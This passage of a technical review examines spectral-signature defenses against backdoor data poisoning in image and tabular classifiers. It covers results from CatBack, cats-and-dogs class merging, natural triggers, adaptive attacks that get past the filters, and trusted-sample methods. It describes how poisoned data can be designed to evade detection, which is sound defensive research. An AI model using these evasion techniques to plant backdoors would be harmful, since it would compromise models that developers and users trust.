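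The two groups also trained their networks differently. Khaddaj and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 for 24 passes through the data and reached a clean accuracy of 86% to 87%. Hayase and colleagues trained a 32-layer network for 200 passes in their pixel and wave experiments, and their networks reached at least 91% in every experiment. Less training may leave features that separate less clearly or fit a normal distribution less well. Jin and colleagues had already found that longer training made the 2018 defense succeed more often.

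Khaddaj and colleagues do not explain the disagreement, and neither group varied these factors one at a time. Tamang still describes SPECTRE as better than the original defense under several attacks. That was true in the 2021 experiments, but it may not hold for a different network or training schedule.

### Backdoors in tables

The original defense has had trouble with data other than images, and whitening might also matter there. In *CatBack*, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025) attacked models trained on tables with numerical columns, such as age, and categorical ones, such as occupation. Their attack turns each category into a number based on its frequency, then uses a trained model to find one set of changes that pushes rows towards the target class. The attacker applies these changes to a random share of the rows, relabels those rows and converts the numbers back into categories. With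 1% of the rows poisoned, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time in most tests.

In tests on five datasets with 2% of the rows poisoned, spectral signatures failed in more than 75% of cases, even though the defense was given the exact poison rate. The main exception was a bank-marketing dataset, where it found most of the poison. Halving the share of rows used to design the trigger made complete removal harder on that dataset.

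Only about 0.2% of the rows in the credit-card fraud dataset are fraudulent, so relabelling 2% of all rows as fraud makes the target class more than 90% poison. The 2018 score can't work at that level of contamination, so the failure on this dataset is little evidence of how hard the trigger is to detect.

In the other four datasets, contamination was only about 4% to 8%, so a large share of poison can't explain the failures there. The clean rows may vary more in other directions than along Δ, as in the image experiments, or the models may hardly separate clean rows from poisoned ones. Whitening would help only in the first case. Tajalli and colleagues did not test SPECTRE, which could have helped distinguish the two cases.

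## Can the defense tell a backdoor from an ordinary minority feature?

The outlier score depends only on where examples lie in feature space. If a small group of genuine examples lies far from the rest of its class, the top singular vector v can point toward that group instead of toward any poison. Two NeurIPS reviewers of the paper by Tran and colleagues raised this problem, and one asked whether a task such as telling mammals from objects would make the defense unusable.

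### Cats and dogs merged into "pets"

In the published paper, Tran and colleagues tested the defense on a mixed class by merging CIFAR-10's cats and dogs into a single class, "pets", and running 16 attacks. Eight attacks added a trigger to cars and labelled them "pets", and the other eight added a trigger to cats and dogs and labelled them "automobile". Each group of eight used four triggers at poison ratios of 5% and 10%.

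| Attack | Attack success before filtering | Poisoned images left per run | Attack success after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars labelled "pets" | 89.8% to 99.7% | 0 | 0.0% to 0.3% |
| Pets labelled "automobile" | 94.4% to 99.6% | 0 to 6 | 0.0% to 0.3% |

The filter missed no poisoned images when the mixed class was the target. When the poison itself was a mixture of cats and dogs, the filter missed 14 images in total, all in the four of those runs where the attack had worked least well.

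The variance formula for clean and poisoned groups also applies to two clean groups, so we can use it to estimate how demanding this test was. If a class is half cats and half dogs, and their means are a distance ‖Γ‖ apart, that gap adds a variance of ‖Γ‖²/4. At a poison ratio of 10%, the gap between clean and poisoned examples adds only about ‖Δ‖²/12. Ignoring all other variation, for v to point toward the poison, the poisoned mean has to be about 1.7 times as far from the clean mean as the cat mean is from the dog mean, or about 2.3 times as far at a ratio of 5%.

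Cars evidently met that condition, but cats and dogs are an easy pair for the defense, and merging planes with frogs would have been a harder test. Cats and dogs look alike, and a CIFAR-10 network trained on clean data already confuses some of them. Once they share a label, training no longer pushes the network to separate them. Tran and colleagues wanted to increase the variance within the class, but they don't report how much it increased.

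After reading the reply to the reviews, one reviewer still objected that nobody had tried the algorithm on genuine outliers or strongly mixed classes. Great Danes are very different from chihuahuas, the reviewer wrote, but other breeds fill the space between them, so a class of dogs has high variance without containing separate groups. These comments don't mention the merged class, but the same reasoning applies to it. The experiment shows that the defense can tolerate some extra variety within a class, but not what happens when a class splits into distant clusters or when one of those clusters is small.

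### When the outliers are genuine

A small cluster of genuine examples is harder to tell from poison because it resembles poison in size as well as in distance. If the two poisoned points in the toy class of ten were instead unusual but genuine birds, they would get the same scores as before, and the filter would still remove them.

A genuine minority can also keep the filter from removing all the poisoned examples. Suppose the class contains the original eight clean examples, the two poisoned ones at (6, 0), and two genuine but unusual ones at (0, 8). The vector v is now close to vertical. The unusual examples score 44.4 each, the poisoned ones 7.6 each, and the other eight at most 3.7. If the filter removes the three highest-scoring examples, it removes both unusual ones and only one of the two poisoned ones.

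The defense never decides whether a class is poisoned, so it cannot raise a false alarm about one. But a minority feature affects which clean examples the defense removes, and a test of overall accuracy may not reveal their loss.

Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Like Oil and Water*, measured this kind of loss for a different defense, EPIc, which repeatedly removes training examples whose gradients (the weight changes they would produce) are unlike those of other examples. In one task, classifying celebrity photographs as blond or not blond, the smallest group was blond men. They compared the normal defense with a version that could not remove photographs of blond men. The lowest accuracy for any group was 40.5% with the normal defense and 54.8% with the restricted one, while overall accuracy was about 94% with both. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land birds and water birds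 photographed against land or water, the losses were 3 to 7 percentage points, which is within the variation between runs.

They did not test spectral signatures, but another of their experiments came close to doing so. GEORGE is a training method that clusters the features within each class and gives small clusters more weight, so that the network learns minority groups better. On Waterbirds, the smallest cluster contained 98.5% of the poisoned images and 93.4% of the water birds photographed on land, but only 12.5% of the images from the largest groups. The extra weight raised attack success to 15.8%, compared with 0.4% when the researchers kept the poison out of the cluster. Poisoned images and a genuine minority can therefore end up in the same part of feature space, where a filter that looks for small, distant groups would treat them alike.

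### Hats, antlers and tennis balls

Khaddaj and colleagues argue that no score can, in general, separate a backdoor from an ordinary minority feature. Robust statistics can identify corrupt data because it assumes something about the clean data, such as that it roughly follows a normal distribution. Nobody has a comparable description of photographs, and without one, they argue, a trigger is just another feature of the data.

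In one example, an attacker pastes computer-generated hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and leaves the labels alone. A network trained on these photographs is more likely to predict "cat" when someone adds a hat to a picture of something else. Yet every poisoned image is a plausible picture of a cat in a hat, with the correct label. The same dataset could have come from people who photograph their cats in hats. Any filter that works from the data alone must produce the same result in both cases, so it must be wrong in one.

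The second example needs no attacker at training time. Adding a tennis ball to another photograph can make an ordinary network predict ImageNet's "tennis ball" class. Khaddaj and colleagues also cite earlier research that found the same effect on CIFAR-10, where antlers make a network more likely to predict "deer". They write that the tennis ball counts as a backdoor attack by most definitions. But nobody planted any images, so a filter that removed the images responsible would have to remove ordinary photographs of tennis balls.

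Other researchers have since measured natural backdoors of this kind. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reconstructs triggers from trained networks, and it reports that even in networks with no planted backdoor, these triggers had success rates of 81% on handwritten digits, 74% on traffic signs and 90% on faces. The triggers are computed patterns rather than objects in the training images, so they are weaker evidence about the data than the tennis ball is, but they do show that a working trigger is not proof of tampering. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) hypothesizes that backdoor detectors raise more false alarms on clean networks with such natural weaknesses.

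### What a detector has to assume

If no filter can work on every dataset, each one must rely on some assumption about the data or the attack. Khaddaj and colleagues sort existing defenses by these assumptions. Some assume that the trigger is small, and others that the poisoned examples don't help the network classify clean ones. Spectral signatures, SPECTRE and activation clustering all assume *latent separability*, meaning that poisoned and clean examples lie apart in the network's feature space. An attack can evade a defense by violating its assumption.

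Tran and colleagues acknowledged that their method "crucially relies" on poisoned examples differing from clean ones much more than clean examples differ among themselves. They state the same requirement mathematically in Lemma 3.1.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define a feature as any yes-or-no property of an input, such as whether it contains a hat. Let g(k) be the average margin by which networks favour the assigned label on examples with the feature, when exactly k of the training examples have it. The feature's strength is then

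s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

the improvement from adding one more such example. They assume that the trigger is stronger than every other feature that occurs in the same number of examples.

This measure differs from variance. Grass may account for much of the variation among animal photographs, but adding one more picture with grass hardly changes the network. The assumption is attractive mainly because it is tied to the harm a backdoor does. If a natural feature were stronger than the trigger, it would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the planted one first.

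They checked the assumption on eight CIFAR-10 attacks by calculating how strongly the trigger affected each training example. In seven attacks, this measure separated poisoned examples from clean ones with an AUROC of at least 0.97. In the eighth, a dirty-label attack with a 5% poison rate, the AUROC was only 0.61. The data contained so much poison that more poisoned examples no longer changed the network's output, so the measured strength was close to zero even though the backdoor worked well. Training on random samples of 30% of the data instead of 50% raised the AUROC to 0.99, but the researchers diagnosed the problem by inspecting the poisoned examples, which a defender can't do. Their actual detection scores, calculated without knowing which examples were poisoned, had AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96.

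The new assumption does not solve the minority problem either. Khaddaj and colleagues give a rare dog breed as an example of a strong feature, since a few more pictures of the breed quickly improve accuracy on it. In an unpoisoned dataset, some natural feature has to be the strongest, and their filter would remove examples of it because it removes the examples with the top 10% of scores.

### How far does the argument reach?

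The argument rules out a detector that works on every dataset without assumptions, but a detector could still work against most real attacks on most real datasets. Spam filters have the same limitation, since a fraudster can copy a genuine message word for word, but they are still useful.

The hat example is convincing because the label is correct and the picture is ordinary, but in many attacks neither is true. A plane labelled "bird" is mislabelled whatever the rest of the dataset looks like, and a person who inspects it can use knowledge that the data doesn't contain. The spectral score could help that person by ranking a few hundred suspicious images first, even if half of them turn out to be unusual birds. The published algorithm deletes the images automatically, without human review.

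The comparison by Khaddaj and colleagues, described in the previous section, tested defenses against planted triggers on CIFAR-10, so it did not measure how the spectral score would rank cats in hats. If hats appeared in few of the cat photographs and changed the features of those photographs only slightly, v would probably align with some other variation in the features.

A developer may not want a network to answer "cat" because of a hat, even if no attacker was involved. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) suggests that researchers could adapt backdoor defenses, including those based on spectral signatures, to find misleading correlations in ordinary data. It would then be an advantage that the score doesn't depend on where a feature came from, but the right response would often be to collect more examples of the minority rather than delete the few that exist.

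### Are spectral signatures a barrier to attackers?

The separability assumption could still be safe if attackers were unable to violate it. Tran and colleagues nearly suggested that they are unable to when they described spectral signatures as a barrier to undetectable attacks.

Qi, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, tested whether the barrier holds. They designed two attacks that weaken the separation by changing only the training data. One adapts an ordinary patch attack, and the other a blended attack, which overlays a faint picture on the whole image. The table gives their results for spectral signatures on CIFAR-10, where each attack used 150 mislabelled images.

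| Attack | Poisoned images removed | Attack success, no defense | Attack success after filtering and retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patch | 98.0% | 99.9% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary blended | 53.8% | 89.0% | 58.6% |
| Adapted blended | 13.3% | 76.5% | 62.0% |
| Adapted patch | 10.0% | 97.5% | 93.1% |

Random removal would have caught about 4% of the poison, so the filter still did slightly better than chance against the adapted attacks, but not nearly well enough to stop them. SPECTRE did no better, removing 6.9% of the poison in the adapted blended attack and none in the adapted patch attack, although it had removed at least 96% in each of the six ordinary attacks.

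The contrast between 98% and 10% overstates the effect of the adaptation. The adapted patch attack uses several patches, and when Qi and colleagues used the same patches without adapting the attack, the filter removed 62.7% of the poison. The ordinary blended attack also survived the filter, and after retraining it succeeded almost as often as its adapted version. An attacker with 150 images may therefore not need a special design to get past spectral signatures. The adapted attacks matter more as evidence against stronger filters, such as SPECTRE, that rely on the same assumption.

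The filter's results varied across other networks, removing 59% and 53% of the poison from the two adapted attacks with VGG-16 but only about 3% with MobileNetV2. Qi and colleagues took features from just before the final classification step, later than the block Tran and colleagues used, so an earlier layer might have preserved more of the difference.

The attacks became much easier to detect with 1,000 poisoned images. Even with 150, the features of poisoned and clean images still differed somewhat. Qi and colleagues showed this by using the true labels to find the boundary that best separates the two groups. They leave open whether an attacker who controls only the data could make the groups completely indistinguishable.

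A theoretical result from October 2026 does establish a barrier, but of a different kind. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) studies the rule by which a backdoored model decides whether an input is a trigger. It shows that an attacker cannot install a rule that no defender could ever work out, if the rule enters training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The model learns the rule from labelled examples, so a defender who has as many of them can repeat the training. But the defender must already know which of those examples are triggers, and these are what the spectral filter is meant to identify. Kaneko states that recovering the rule is a separate problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

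### Do trusted examples help?

If a defender can't tell from the data alone which variation is genuine, they can bring in outside evidence. *SCR* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 30 trusted images per class. For each suspect example, it finds the weighted average of the class's trusted features that is closest to the example's own features, then subtracts it to leave the part that the trusted images can't account for. It then looks for a shift that many examples in a class share, and filters the class only if that shift is far larger than is typical of the other classes.

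Their experiments support the reviewers' concern that natural variation interferes with detection. When they subtracted the plain average of the trusted images instead of fitting an average to each example, the share of poison caught fell from above 99% to 91% on CIFAR-10, 77% on CIFAR-100 and 44% on Tiny ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes. When they filtered every class instead of only the suspicious ones, they wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of the clean examples. When they fitted the averages and filtered only suspicious classes, the method flagged no class in the unpoisoned versions of the three datasets.

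The method also caught 98.6% of the poison in the adapted blended attack on CIFAR-10. However, Yang and colleagues used 500 mislabelled images, compared with Qi and colleagues' 150, and more poison makes these attacks easier to find. In Yang and colleagues' test, SPECTRE caught 83.4% of the poison when given the target class and the number of poisoned images, compared with 6.9% in Qi and colleagues' test. So the new result doesn't yet show that trusted images defeat the attack at its most effective size. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) also reports success against the adapted blended attack, but its method detects whether a trained network has a backdoor and does not identify the poisoned examples.

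Thirty images is also a small sample for a class with rare subgroups. If a subgroup makes up 1% of a class, a random sample of 30 contains none of it about 74% of the time. The trusted images then can't account for the features its members share, and those features could look like poison. Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues expect this problem for any defense that relies on a small clean sample. They suggest that a sample chosen to cover every subgroup might avoid it, but enough labelled minority examples may be hard to collect, and the defender would first have to know which subgroups exist.
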